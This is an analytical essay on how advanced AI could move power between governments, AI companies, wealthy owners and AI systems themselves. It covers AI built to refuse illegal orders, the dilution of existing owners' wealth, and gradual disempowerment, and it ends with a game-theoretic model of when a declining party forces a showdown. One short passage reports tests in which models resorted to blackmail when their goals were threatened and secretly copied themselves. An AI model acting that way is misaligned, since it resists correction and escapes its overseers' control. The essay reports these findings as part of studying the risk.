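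Madison's answer was to set powerful people against one another, and Ball favours something similar for AI. Ball wants to prevent any person or small group from dominating the rest, but does not want to spread power as widely as possible, because a world in which any individual could easily kill thousands would also be badly balanced. Many powerful people have a selfish reason to help, since most of them would lose if a rival took control of everything.

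Rivalry between groups with about equally good AI could work well against a would-be dictator, but it would protect the public much less. Five groups with AI armies could hold each other in check for a century without consulting anyone else. In the past, a faction short of soldiers or money had a reason to seek popular support, but AI could supply both. Factions still need votes where elections decide who governs, so rivalry protects the public best there. Safeguards can also favour one side. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company's leaders to seize power but easier for officials.

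### AI that refuses orders

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, its builders could design it to refuse some orders, as human staff sometimes do. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call government AI agents that aren't designed to follow the law "AI henchmen", and warn that they might carry out illegal orders much more readily than human staff would. In Lawfare, they propose that governments use AI agents for high-stakes work only if the agents are trained to refuse to break constitutional and criminal law. The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* include an argument for using law rather than morality as the standard, because law comes from a short list of written sources and courts exist to settle what it means.

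Anthropic already trains its Claude models to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic's document describing how the models should behave, compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* emphasises that Claude is supposed to refuse even when the request comes from Anthropic.

Relying on AI to refuse orders could in one respect be better than relying on human conscience, because nobody can threaten an AI system's family or offer it a promotion. But copies of the same model may all obey or all refuse together. Suppose an order to shoot has to pass through 100 officers, each with a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. If the officers decide independently, the order gets through with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If they are replaced by copies of one model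 that all make the same decision, with a 5% chance of refusing, the order gets through 95% of the time. Real officers influence one another and a single refusal rarely stops an army, so the true difference is smaller. Still, AI has to refuse far more reliably than any one soldier to provide the same protection.

Whoever decides what the AI will refuse can also change it. Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend, and notes that it leaves open who is in charge of amending it. Another Lawfare article objects to the word "constitution", because a real one limits rulers to protect the people they rule. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, so a special version for an army need not follow it. A government could avoid Anthropic by training its own AI or by retraining an open-weight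 model not to refuse.

A further weakness of AI that follows the law is that a ruler who controls the legislature can legalize an order to shoot protesters before giving it. Some human soldiers would still refuse, while an AI system built only to obey the law would shoot. A broader standard like Anthropic's might prevent this, but then a company's view of what is legitimate would override the law, and many elected governments would refuse to buy such a system.

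Refusal therefore gives the most protection where the law is still sound and the government cannot easily get AI elsewhere. If the government trains its own models, people outside the chain of command would need access to inspect them and AI good enough to find a hidden loyalty.

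## The case that owners of existing wealth lose their share

Today's owners could lose influence even if courts kept protecting their property. The AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a case in which people own all the capital when labour-replacing AI arrives, the change takes decades and nobody uses force. People would then live on the profits of an economy run by AI systems, as landed aristocrats once lived on rents. Millidge still expects their share of the economy to shrink towards zero. The precedent is the aristocracy, which, according to *Social class and the spirit of capitalism*, was not the main beneficiary of the Industrial Revolution despite its superior wealth and education.

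Millidge's argument is mainly about AI systems that own property and act for themselves. Much of it also applies to today's rich families, who could fall behind the human founders of new companies.

### Why new wealth goes to newcomers

Millidge's first reason is that capital changes form. Before industrialisation, most capital was land, which had fairly predictable yields. Factories and railways were riskier but could grow much faster, so industrialists who started with little overtook landowners. After AI, the assets that matter might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet. To keep its share, a family that owns office buildings would have to recognise those assets early and sell the buildings while they still fetched a good price.

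Buying a little of everything may not protect existing owners' share of wealth, because index funds mostly hold established companies, while Millidge thinks most of the growth in a technological upheaval comes from new ones. Even a professional investor can't buy into every start-up in Silicon Valley, and some start-ups grow so quickly on so little money that their founders have no need to sell a stake. Trammell and Patel point to some indirect ways to invest in private firms. A listed company such as Microsoft can own part of a private one such as OpenAI, and banks lend their customers' savings to private firms. But the savers earn only low interest, no matter how fast the borrower grows.

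Trammell answers that private firms account for less than a fifth of the value of American companies, but they could still account for most of the growth in that value. Suppose private firms make up 20% of corporate wealth and grow by 50% in a year, while listed firms grow by 5%. For every $100 of wealth at the start, private firms add $10 and listed firms add $4, so someone who owns a slice of the whole stock market misses 71% of the new wealth. Some of that 71%, though, goes to private investors who were already rich.

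Millidge's third reason is that owners don't know how much their capital is worth to the people who use it. Suppose one company owns all the data centres, and three businesses want to rent one each. A data centre is worth $10 million a year to the first, $20 million to the second and $30 million to the third. If the owner knew this, it could charge each business the full amount and collect $60 million. Otherwise it has to set a single price, and the best one is $20 million. Two businesses pay, and the one that would have paid $30 million keeps $10 million.

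Leakage is the fraction of newly created wealth that goes to newcomers instead of existing owners. In this example, the two rented data centres produce $50 million of value and $10 million of it goes to newcomers, so leakage is 20%. Leakage would be higher if several owners competed for tenants. It is also likely to be high when a technology is new, because the businesses using it understand its prospects better than their landlords do.

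### How fast a share shrinks

Fast growth then dilutes old holdings. Millidge considers it essentially mathematically impossible for owners to keep control of a growing economy unless they capture all the new value.

Suppose total wealth doubles in each round, and newcomers take a fraction L of the new wealth. Existing owners, including newcomers from earlier rounds, divide the rest in proportion to what they hold. After each round, the original owners have 1 + (1 − L) dollars for every dollar they had before. Because total wealth has doubled, their share of it is multiplied by (1 + (1 − L)) / 2.

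| Leakage | Doublings until the share halves | Years if the economy grows 3% a year | Years if it grows 30% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 138 | about 3,200 | about 365 |
| 10% | 13.5 | about 317 | about 36 |
| 50% | 2.4 | about 57 | about 6 |

Millidge uses a simpler rule, in which the original owners lose a fraction L of their share each round and keep (1 − L)^n of it after n rounds. Their share then halves after 69 rounds at 1% leakage, 6.6 rounds at 10% and one round at 50%. The decline looks about twice as fast because this rule leaves out the wealth that existed before the round began. That is a fair approximation only if the economy grows many times over in each round, meaning it doubles many times per round.

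Under either rule, steady leakage eventually takes almost everything, but the economy may stop growing before that happens. People now use about 20 trillion watts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, which is roughly 44 doublings more. If wealth grew in step with energy use until people and machines were using all the Sun's output, the original owners would still have 80% of all wealth at 1% leakage, 10% at 10% leakage, and about 0.0003% at 50%. So the argument depends on the leakage rate and the number of doublings left, and it is weak at 1% leakage.

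Millidge guesses that existing owners now get less than half of new value, but offers no measurement. In one example, Anthropic's seven founders each held between 3.6% and 3.7% of its ordinary shares before its planned stock market listing, or about a quarter in total, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Employees hold some of the rest. The founders' share of the whole company is somewhat smaller, because business partners hold a separate class of shares. If 25% of new value goes to people other than existing owners, the original owners' share of wealth halves after the economy doubles 5.2 times, which takes about 14 years at 30% annual growth. But Anthropic is an exceptional success, and much of the economy's growth happens in older companies, where no founders receive a quarter of the new value.

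Leakage could also fall if investors come to own the AI that founds companies, as Trammell and Patel expect. Millidge's conclusion requires AI systems that keep what they earn, but Millidge sees little direct commercial reason to build them and wants governments to prevent them. Businesses might still build them gradually, because an agent that can pursue a goal for months without supervision is worth more than one that needs constant instructions.

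Until then, the dilution would mostly benefit human newcomers, and the old owners would still become much richer in absolute terms. After ten doublings at 50% leakage, they would own only 5.6% of the economy but have about 58 times their original wealth.

### Ownership without control

Owners may have little influence over the companies they own. Managers know far more about a company than its investors do, and an investor with stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. Millidge expects this to get worse when AI systems run companies faster than any shareholder can follow, so people could lose control of their companies well before they lose ownership.

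Anthropic's share structure is an extreme version of this separation, as Fortune (2026) describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas...*. Under its October 2026 filing, the public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each and together have 49.9% of the vote on general shareholder matters. A single Class F share, owned by a company of the seven founders, has the other 50.1%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders decide by majority how to vote that share, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders.

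The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects a majority of Anthropic's board and can remove those directors. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, though it can replace the directors it elected. The trust's special share and the founders' carry no right to profits.

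The founders' votes also don't depend on how much of the company they own, and new share issues can't dilute them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. After the listing, the founders would own about 22% of the ordinary shares. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Doing so immediately would leave them with about 4.5% of the ordinary shares, and they would still decide most votes. Their special power ends once the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. Even then, investors could not replace the whole board at one meeting. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would serve staggered three-year terms, and that the trust's power to choose most of them has no end date, though it can be amended.

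Elon Musk has about 42% of the rights to SpaceX's profits and over 80% of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). Outside investors can therefore own most of the company's economic value and still lose every vote.

Investors sometimes have more power than the rules give them. OpenAI's directors had no duty to make money for shareholders when they dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within five days, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's own staff, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts. According to Fortune's June 2026 report on a Harvard Law School paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, only three companies have ever given people charged with protecting the company's mission the power to override investors, and two of those arrangements have already broken down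 at least once.

A company that still needs money can't ignore the people who supply it, and Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. But OpenAI's investors also had the staff on their side. If AI did the staff's work, investors would lose that support, and they would have less power over a company that could pay for its own growth.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could gradually lose influence as institutions come to rely on AI, but one reader commented that investors who only want a return may not mind. Shareholders today often have no idea what their companies are doing, yet they happily buy shares because companies mostly act in their interest. The reader expects AI-run companies to pass most of their surplus on to shareholders in the same way. That would protect the owners' wealth but give them no say in how the most capable AI systems behave, unless they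 could buy it with their dividends.

### Owners with loyal AI

The main reply to Millidge is that past owners lost out because the people working for them had other aims and knew more than they did. Well-aligned AI, which reliably does what the person it serves would want, could solve both problems. With such AI, an aristocrat who held 2% of the country's wealth would have entered the Industrial Revolution with the equivalent of 2% of its engineers and factory managers, all devoted to the aristocrat's interests. This is Christiano's model with AI managers, which would spot new kinds of capital early, know what each borrower could afford to pay, and run companies as the owner wished, so leakage would fall towards zero.

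The reply holds only if loyal AI is as productive as AI that serves nobody. If loyal AI earned lower returns, its owners would fall behind just as impatient savers do. Owners may also have to choose between staying informed and keeping up, since a company that waits for its shareholders to understand each decision could lose to one that doesn't. They could let AI make every decision and keep the right to spend the profits, but then they would depend on that right being honoured.

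It also matters whose interests AI serves. Owning 1% of the world's shares doesn't give an investor control of 1% of its AI. Companies and governments build the most capable systems, and an investor who rents one gets an adviser that works within its developer's rules.

Even perfectly obedient AI could move wealth out of human hands. Jan Kulveit has described a philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science and has AI govern it, because people would be less reliable guardians. The foundation keeps the rights to its discoveries and reinvests the income. The philanthropist may later regret this, but no person receives the money or can redirect it. If enough rich people did the same, the human share of capital could fall close to zero.

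### Whether property rights would survive

Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) argues more broadly that economists' models take for granted things that very capable AI could change. Its targets include Trammell and Patel's essay and *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by the economist Daron Acemoglu.

The most important of these assumptions is that property rights are secure. Owning something often means that a state or company keeps a database record with the owner's name on it. That record has value only while the state can detect violations, has the force to stop them and is willing to use it. Forecasting that owners will keep their share therefore also requires forecasting who will govern, which a growth model cannot do.

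Kulveit thinks the division between capital and labour may also break down. AI can multiply like capital, learn and invent like a worker, and perhaps own itself. If AI systems have goals and money of their own, their spending on those goals is consumption, which only people do in standard models.

Those models also assume that people's wishes are fairly stable. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with adults, who can change what the child wants just by pointing out consequences or offering new experiences. A five-year-old can inherit a fortune, but adults decide what happens to it. Owners whose AI advisers shape what they want might be in much the same position, even if they keep all their legal rights.

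Kulveit supposes that a forecast relies on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 0.6% chance that all ten hold, but this overstates the problem because the assumptions are not independent. If AI is well aligned and governments remain stable, property rights, human ownership and stable preferences probably all survive.

Kulveit does not object to a narrow model whose builders state its limits, and Trammell and Patel say they are only exploring what follows from Piketty's model once capital drives growth. The problem arises when readers repeat the conclusion without the conditions. Academic publishing may make this worse. An economist commenting on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* agreed with most of it and added that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, so small changes to old ones are much easier to publish.

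Property rights might last if AI systems could own property themselves, as Guive Assadi proposes in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026). The AI systems would then have a stake in keeping property secure, because taking people's wealth could disrupt the capital markets that the systems' own wealth depended on. Unlike some similar proposals, this one doesn't require AI to have any use for human workers.

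Assadi's argument is weaker if AI systems can agree to take only what people own and assure one another that they will stop there. Even if the plan works, it creates the newcomers Millidge worries about. People would be more likely to keep what they have, but a growing share of new wealth would go to AI.

A contributor to the AI 2027 scenario offers another defence of property in the comments on *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay that doubts property would survive superintelligence. The contributor thinks AI may go on following its developer's written rules, including a rule against breaking the law. The officials and executives who could change those rules are mostly rich and have reason to keep money valuable, and events may move too fast for anyone to design a replacement for it. Another reader objected that in the scenario a committee overseeing the AI seems to replace shareholders as the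 ruling class. The contributor answered that money still matters in that ending, where some billionaires become trillionaires. But even the richest of them rank below the few people who control the AI, so owners could keep their share of wealth and still lose most of their influence.

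## The case that power moves from states to AI companies, small groups and AI systems

Even the richest owners may end up with less influence than the people who control the AI. At present those people mostly run a few companies, but later they could belong to small groups that no state can supervise. People could also leave so much to AI systems that nobody would be able to control the outcome.

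### Decisions that companies now make

In the 1940s, governments decided whether to build nuclear weapons, how fast to build them and who could learn the method. Companies make most of the equivalent decisions about frontier AI. Chesterman observes in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) that private firms choose what to build, how quickly, with which safeguards and when to release it.

A government would have to understand what an AI company was doing before it could overrule the company. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, for which OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, the computing power used to train it or how the company had put together the data. Officials who lack both this information and the staff and chips to run their own tests have to rely on what the company tells them.

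States may also learn of AI companies' most important decisions too late. In a June 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball calls the leading AI companies a new centre of political and economic power and compares their rise to the birth of modern finance in the Dutch Republic and Britain. He expects companies to make their most important decisions before any public release, when they choose how to use a new model internally and whether to let it do AI research. A law that applies only once a model is on sale would not cover those decisions.

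Companies gain further leverage by becoming hard to replace. Ball mentions that Project Maven, a US military AI programme, shrank missile-targeting teams from 2,000 people to 20. If the other 1,980 have moved to different jobs, the military can't quickly go back to the old method when its supplier raises the price.

### How states and companies strengthen and weaken each other

States and companies also help each other. Singh and Reuel sort dealings between states and companies into four types, by which side acts and whether the other side gains or loses power.

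Their example of a company weakening a state is Meta, which owns Facebook. Russian operators used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election, and Meta's recommendation algorithms helped spread their posts. In Russia, people used Facebook and Instagram to read news that the state media left out, until the government banned both in 2022. Neither case shows Meta taking over a state's power, because Russia was the one that gained influence in the United States, and the Russian government could still shut Meta out of its own country.

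The European Union is an example of a group of states weakening companies. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to submit to outside audits, and it allows fines of up to 6% of annual turnover, or $6 billion for a company with $100 billion in annual sales.

In China, the AI company DeepSeek has strengthened the state. Its models run in hundreds of products and government services, including surveillance systems that report to the security services. The models also do not answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

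The US government has strengthened its AI companies. In January 2025 President Trump repealed President Biden's order on AI safety and endorsed Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres and other AI infrastructure by 2029.

One type can turn into another. DeepSeek makes the Chinese state stronger today, but the company could gain leverage over that state if the security services came to depend on its software. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that their framework leaves out such later effects and doesn't measure how much power shifts. It therefore can't be used to determine which side is gaining power overall. That would be hard to measure in cases like Stargate, which could make OpenAI stronger relative to the US government and the US government stronger relative to China.

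### Force, electricity and rival suppliers

Every data centre stands on some country's land, and the people who run AI companies live where police can arrest them. Unlike the East India Company, no AI company has an army or collects taxes. Singh and Reuel point out that governments can also cut off a company's electricity or chip supply. The threat grows as AI needs more electricity. They cite a forecast that the world's data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice as much as now.

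Chesterman considers American limits on chip exports good evidence that some states still have this kind of power, but he also describes how easily a state can stop using it. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the parameters of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Most countries have no advanced chips to withhold and can only refuse a company access to their market.

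ECAEF's essay *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026) discusses the US government's dispute with Anthropic. It argues that governments will not let companies act independently once AI affects military power or national security, and that the state will capture the companies. If so, AI companies could have only a short time in which they make their own decisions.

A state risks harming itself if it uses force against a supplier it needs. Ball concedes that the US government could commandeer computing power under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. He thinks it won't, because the government and the companies depend on each other, much as European rulers and owners of capital did in the sociologist Charles Tilly's account. He adds that if every bank, university and industry uses AI, they will all have reason to oppose confiscation. Ball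 was about to join OpenAI, which would benefit if he were right, but his reasoning doesn't depend on his job.

A state can also use competition between companies to limit what they charge. Suppose a ministry pays $50 million a year for an AI system, a rival offers an equally good one at the same price, and switching would cost $20 million once. The first company can charge at most $20 million extra in total before the ministry would save money by switching. Without a rival, the company could charge as much as the system is worth to the ministry, which might be hundreds of millions a year.

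Rival AI companies still cooperate when they want the same thing. Google and OpenAI both asked the Trump administration to relax copyright limits on training data. So competition protects a government from any one supplier better than from the industry as a whole.

### Between an absent state and a despotic one

Influence could also spread to people and groups far smaller than today's AI companies. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) ask what happens to free countries after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who call the state "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes, and argue that freedom survives only in a narrow corridor between two extremes. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, provide basic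 services or protect people's rights, while a despotic Leviathan is strong enough to suppress everyone else. In the corridor between them, the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other.

The corridor is narrow because a police force that can stop robbers can also stop protesters, and because officials and private groups both keep trying to gain power. New technology also shifts the balance. Factories brought many workers together, which made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Bullock and colleagues think democracies stayed in the corridor in the early twentieth century partly by offering workers social security and collective bargaining. Social media later made it easier to organise against governments of every kind.

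AI could leave a state too weak to stay in the corridor if private groups adopt it faster than the state does. Suppose a country has 100,000 companies and a tax office that can audit 10,000 of them a year. Cheating saves a company $10,000, and getting caught costs it $120,000. With a 10% chance of an audit, the expected cost of cheating is $12,000, so it doesn't pay. Then AI makes companies so easy to set up and run that their number grows to a million. The same office can audit only 1% of them, the expected cost falls to $1,200, and cheating pays. Tax revenue drops, and the state has less money for auditors.

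Bullock and colleagues expect a contest between people who want to monitor activity and people who want to hide it. AI could invent false identities and design financial structures too complex for an ordinary inspector to follow. Even honest activity could become hard to supervise if billions of AI agents were trading and signing contracts for their users. The state could also lose its ability to decide. If a regulator takes two years to write a rule, the product may no longer exist by the time the rule is ready, and private organisations that coordinate thousands of AI agents may have already settled the matter among themselves.

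The state's control over force could weaken too. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) warn in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that AI could help criminals or terrorists design and make weapons of mass destruction. Small groups with money and access can also gain power without weapons. Atal, Utrata and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley billionaires are gaining global power through their control over infrastructure, political institutions and ideas.

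But the tax office can use AI too. If AI lets it audit 100,000 companies a year, the chance of an audit returns to 10% and cheating stops paying. If it audits all one million, nobody can cheat or even make a small mistake unnoticed, and the country begins to move towards despotism. Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't always enforce them. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police rarely punish people for this, but the US road safety regulator made Tesla recall the software in 2022.

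Buying AI doesn't guarantee that a state will use it well. Bullock and colleagues cite a field trial in which software identified fraudulent firms for a tax department, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because it had no clear procedure. In 2023 the US government listed more than 1,000 of its own uses of AI, but most processed data or advised officials. A company that lets AI agents act on their own could move much faster.

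A state can also be despotic towards some people and absent for others. The US tax authority audits many poor families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check. Rich people's returns are more complicated and take more skill to check. More capable AI could correct this imbalance by checking those returns too, unless rich people used AI to make them even more complicated.

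To keep countries in the corridor, Bullock and colleagues recommend human oversight of government AI and technology that lets officials check a fact without seeing the underlying data. For example, a tax office could confirm that a company had paid what it owed without learning who its customers were. Such tools would help only if the government agreed to limit what it could see.

### Institutions that run without people

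The third possibility is that AI systems end up with influence that nobody deliberately gave them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit wrote with Raymond Douglas and others, starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want. People influence these systems openly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions have also had to serve people because they couldn't run without them. People have always had this second kind of influence, so it is easy to overlook.

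Besides making rulers less dependent on soldiers and taxpayers, AI could change whom the economy produces for. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to workers as pay, so the economy mostly produces things for people who earn money by working. If wages collapse and no other income replaces them, businesses will make less for households and more for whoever still has money, which may increasingly mean AI companies buying chips and power stations.

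Culture has also depended on people, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI can write, recommend and repeat ideas by itself, so a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it left its human followers worse off.

Kulveit and his colleagues worry most about how these changes reinforce one another. A company replaces its staff with AI and spends some of the savings on lobbying for laws that make replacement easier and on advertising that makes it more acceptable. Other companies then replace more people and have more money to spend in the same way. Expectations can speed this up. If students stop training as accountants because they expect AI to take the work, employers will later have too few accountants and will need the AI.

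Power could move to AI systems without anyone planning it and without the AI seeking power. Elections, parliaments and company boards could all continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing laws mean. If the laws then became too complicated for people to understand, voters would need AI to tell them what their representatives had done.

People might stay wealthy but lose influence over the economy, which *Gradual Disempowerment* calls relative disempowerment. It calls the disempowerment absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment. If a household's income doubles while AI companies bid up the price of land and energy fivefold, the household may no longer be able to heat its home, even though the economy is growing.

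*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems already have enough influence to count as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It bases this on their economic power, their power over what people know and which stories they hear, their authority over decisions, and their power over physical things, and does not claim that they are conscious. Its examples include systems that screen job applicants and approve loans.

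Calling such a system an actor can hide the people responsible for it. If a bank can inspect its loan software, reverse its decisions and replace it next month, the bank still has the power. But if the software handles 10,000 applications a day and the bank's one reviewer checks 50, the bank keeps the right to overrule the software but reviews only 0.5% of its decisions. If it has also dismissed everyone who knew how to judge an application, it may not be able to resume the work itself.

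### Whether people could take control back

One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that the economy, culture and the state keep one another in check. If companies stop serving people, voters can elect a government that regulates them. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that influence between institutions can just as easily work against people, as when tobacco companies spent money to sway both governments and public opinion. Fixing a problem in one institution can also create one in another. If wages collapse and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people will depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

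State adoption of AI and competition between AI companies both limit the companies' power, but they also make this problem worse. A state that adopts AI to keep up with the companies needs fewer people itself. Competition stops any one company from dictating terms, but it also puts companies that wait for human approval at a disadvantage.

The pressure would be harder to resist the more it costs to keep people in charge. If human approval makes a product 2% more expensive, a government can require it and most businesses will survive. If a company run by AI can make the same product for a tenth of the price, the rule will hold only if it also covers imports, and military rivals may refuse to follow it. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't estimate this cost or how quickly the loops would run. Tobacco lobbying and the politics of oil states show that parts of the process can happen, but both involved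 institutions that still needed people.

AI could also help people stay in charge. Bullock and colleagues discuss personal AI systems that learn a citizen's opinions and represent them in more decisions than any voter has time to follow. They think it would be reasonable to use a system that was right in 99% of cases. Over 1,000 decisions, that system would make ten mistakes, possibly on the most important decisions, and the citizen might never notice. Using it would also hand another task to AI, so it would help only if people could check and overrule it.

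AI systems might instead take control deliberately. Negele and colleagues call this active loss of control, as opposed to the passive loss that comes from growing dependence. They cite tests by Anthropic in which models sometimes used blackmail when their goals were threatened, and tests by Apollo Research in which models made hidden copies of themselves. These tests show that models can act against their developers' wishes, but they do not show that models could defeat a government.

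### Who gains in RAND's scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describe eight ways in which AGI could change the world order. They reviewed earlier work and interviewed 26 researchers and geopolitical thinkers, then sorted the scenarios by who gains and whether one or several actors develop AGI.

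| Who gains | Several actors develop AGI | One actor develops AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage (China gains) |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

States come out ahead in four of the eight scenarios, and in two the United States and its adversaries both lose power. Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood, so these counts aren't odds. They call the centralisation of AGI development a crucial determinant of the outcome, but the same four outcomes appear under both centralised and decentralised development, so centralisation seems to matter more for how power changes hands. If many actors have AGI, states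 could lose power because groups outside government become much stronger. If only one project has it, whoever or whatever controls that project could take power from states and might even end up governing the world.

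## The argument that established powers have limited time to act

If whoever controls the leading AI project could one day take power from a government, the government has a reason to act before then. Shareholders, established companies and voters can reason in the same way about what they stand to lose. The argument assumes that an actor's influence over AI falls as AI grows more capable, that early choices (such as who owns the systems, who may inspect them and whose orders they follow) are hard to undo, and that the actor would lose less by acting now than by waiting. Together, these premises imply a window for action, a period in which the actor can still shape AI without unacceptable losses.

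The urgency disappears if any of these premises is false. If an actor's influence is growing, it should wait until it is stronger. If early choices don't last, acting early gains an advantage for only a few years. And if taking control would wreck the AI industry, a government may prefer to have a little control over a thriving industry.

### Lambert's "finite time window"

The version of this argument that circulated in mid-2026 comes from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open-weight models and writes the newsletter Interconnects. In the newsletter's May 2026 post *Some ideas for what comes next*, Lambert wrote that existing power structures were realising "there's a finite time window for them to exert themselves" in AI. Lambert's examples were a papal document of more than 40,000 words on AI, new Chinese limits on where top AI researchers may go, and the US government's decision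 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk while still using its models.

Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, shared the sentence on X. A machine-written summary of that post, traeai's *Existing Power Structures Recognize Finite Window to Influence AI Dynamics*, restated it as a general rule that influence falls as capability grows. Lambert had only described an intuition that powerful people seem to have, and called it "potentially dangerous" because it sets them up for a fight over who controls the technology.

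Lambert returned to the subject in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance* (2026), published on 14 June, two days after the US government made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Lambert writes that the administration took office when AI mostly answered questions, was not ready for AI agents, and now feels it must act fast to make up lost time. Lambert expects Europe, the Middle East and probably China to take AI more seriously too, as they realise they could be left without frontier AI.

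Both essays are evidence of what officials believe, but those beliefs could be wrong. One reason to think the officials are right is that AI companies already make many decisions that governments once made. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) describes this as a break with earlier industrial eras, when dominant firms had great economic influence but governments mostly kept the authority to set rules on competition, labour and finance.

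There are also reasons to expect a loss of influence to last. 80,000 Hours expects concentrated power to reinforce itself, because those who hold it can use their lead in AI to secure their position. Competition also works against institutions that keep people in charge, as *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, so the people most willing to reverse the change would have the least power to do it.

### Whose window it is

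Who has limited time to act depends on whether AI weakens or strengthens incumbents. If AI weakens them, they have to act before they lose their leverage. A government has to act before it depends on one supplier, and an investor before the leading companies can pay for their own growth. If AI strengthens incumbents, the limit applies to people who want to restrain or replace them, such as workers, voters and weaker states.

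L Rudolf L applies the argument to ordinary people. A state has less reason to look after people whose work it no longer needs, so L Rudolf L wants ordinary people to lock in the state's benevolence "while we have leverage", in a form they can reasonably expect to last.

Most people have only part of that leverage. According to L Rudolf L, about 13% of the world's population lives in liberal democracies and 27% in closed autocracies. A Norwegian who loses the power to strike can still vote, but people in a closed autocracy have no meaningful vote, so their time to act may run out when the government stops needing their work.

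Weaker states also have limited time to act. Dean Ball said in March 2026, in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, that foreign officials fear an American president could switch off public services that run on American closed models. A government can avoid this risk most easily before its tax office and hospitals depend on such a model.

When one actor acts in time, another can lose its chance to act. Suppose a legislature gives the president the power to take over any AI model in an emergency. The state has then acted in time to control the companies, but if the president later uses the models to monitor the opposition, voters have lost some of their chance to restrain the state. Advice to "act now" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who should act and against whom.

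### Why a declining party may force a showdown

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in explaining wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight even though fighting destroys things that both sides want. One of his answers is a commitment problem. The rising side would like to promise that it won't exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise. The declining side may then fight while it is still strong. Fear of the terms it will have to accept later is enough, even if it doesn't expect an attack or think its rival is greedy.

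A version with two periods shows when this happens. Suppose a government and an AI company disagree about who decides how the company's models are used. Full control is worth 1 to either side in each of two years, and they can divide it. If the government forces a showdown now, it wins with probability p and whoever wins has full control for both years. The showdown costs the government c. A discount factor d says how much next year counts compared with this year. The government can expect

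p(1 + d) − c

from acting now. With p = 0.8, d = 0.9 and c = 0.1, this comes to 1.42.

If the government waits, the most the company can offer this year is full control, worth 1. Next year the government's chance of winning drops by D. The company then needs to offer only what the government could expect from a showdown at that point, which is p − D − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d(p − D − c).

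The government does better by acting now if

dD > (1 − p) + c(1 − d).

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.21. If the government expects its chance to fall by D = 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.45. It therefore acts, because waiting would be worth only 1.18. If D = 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.18, so it waits, and waiting is worth 1.45. The government is indifferent when D is about 0.23.

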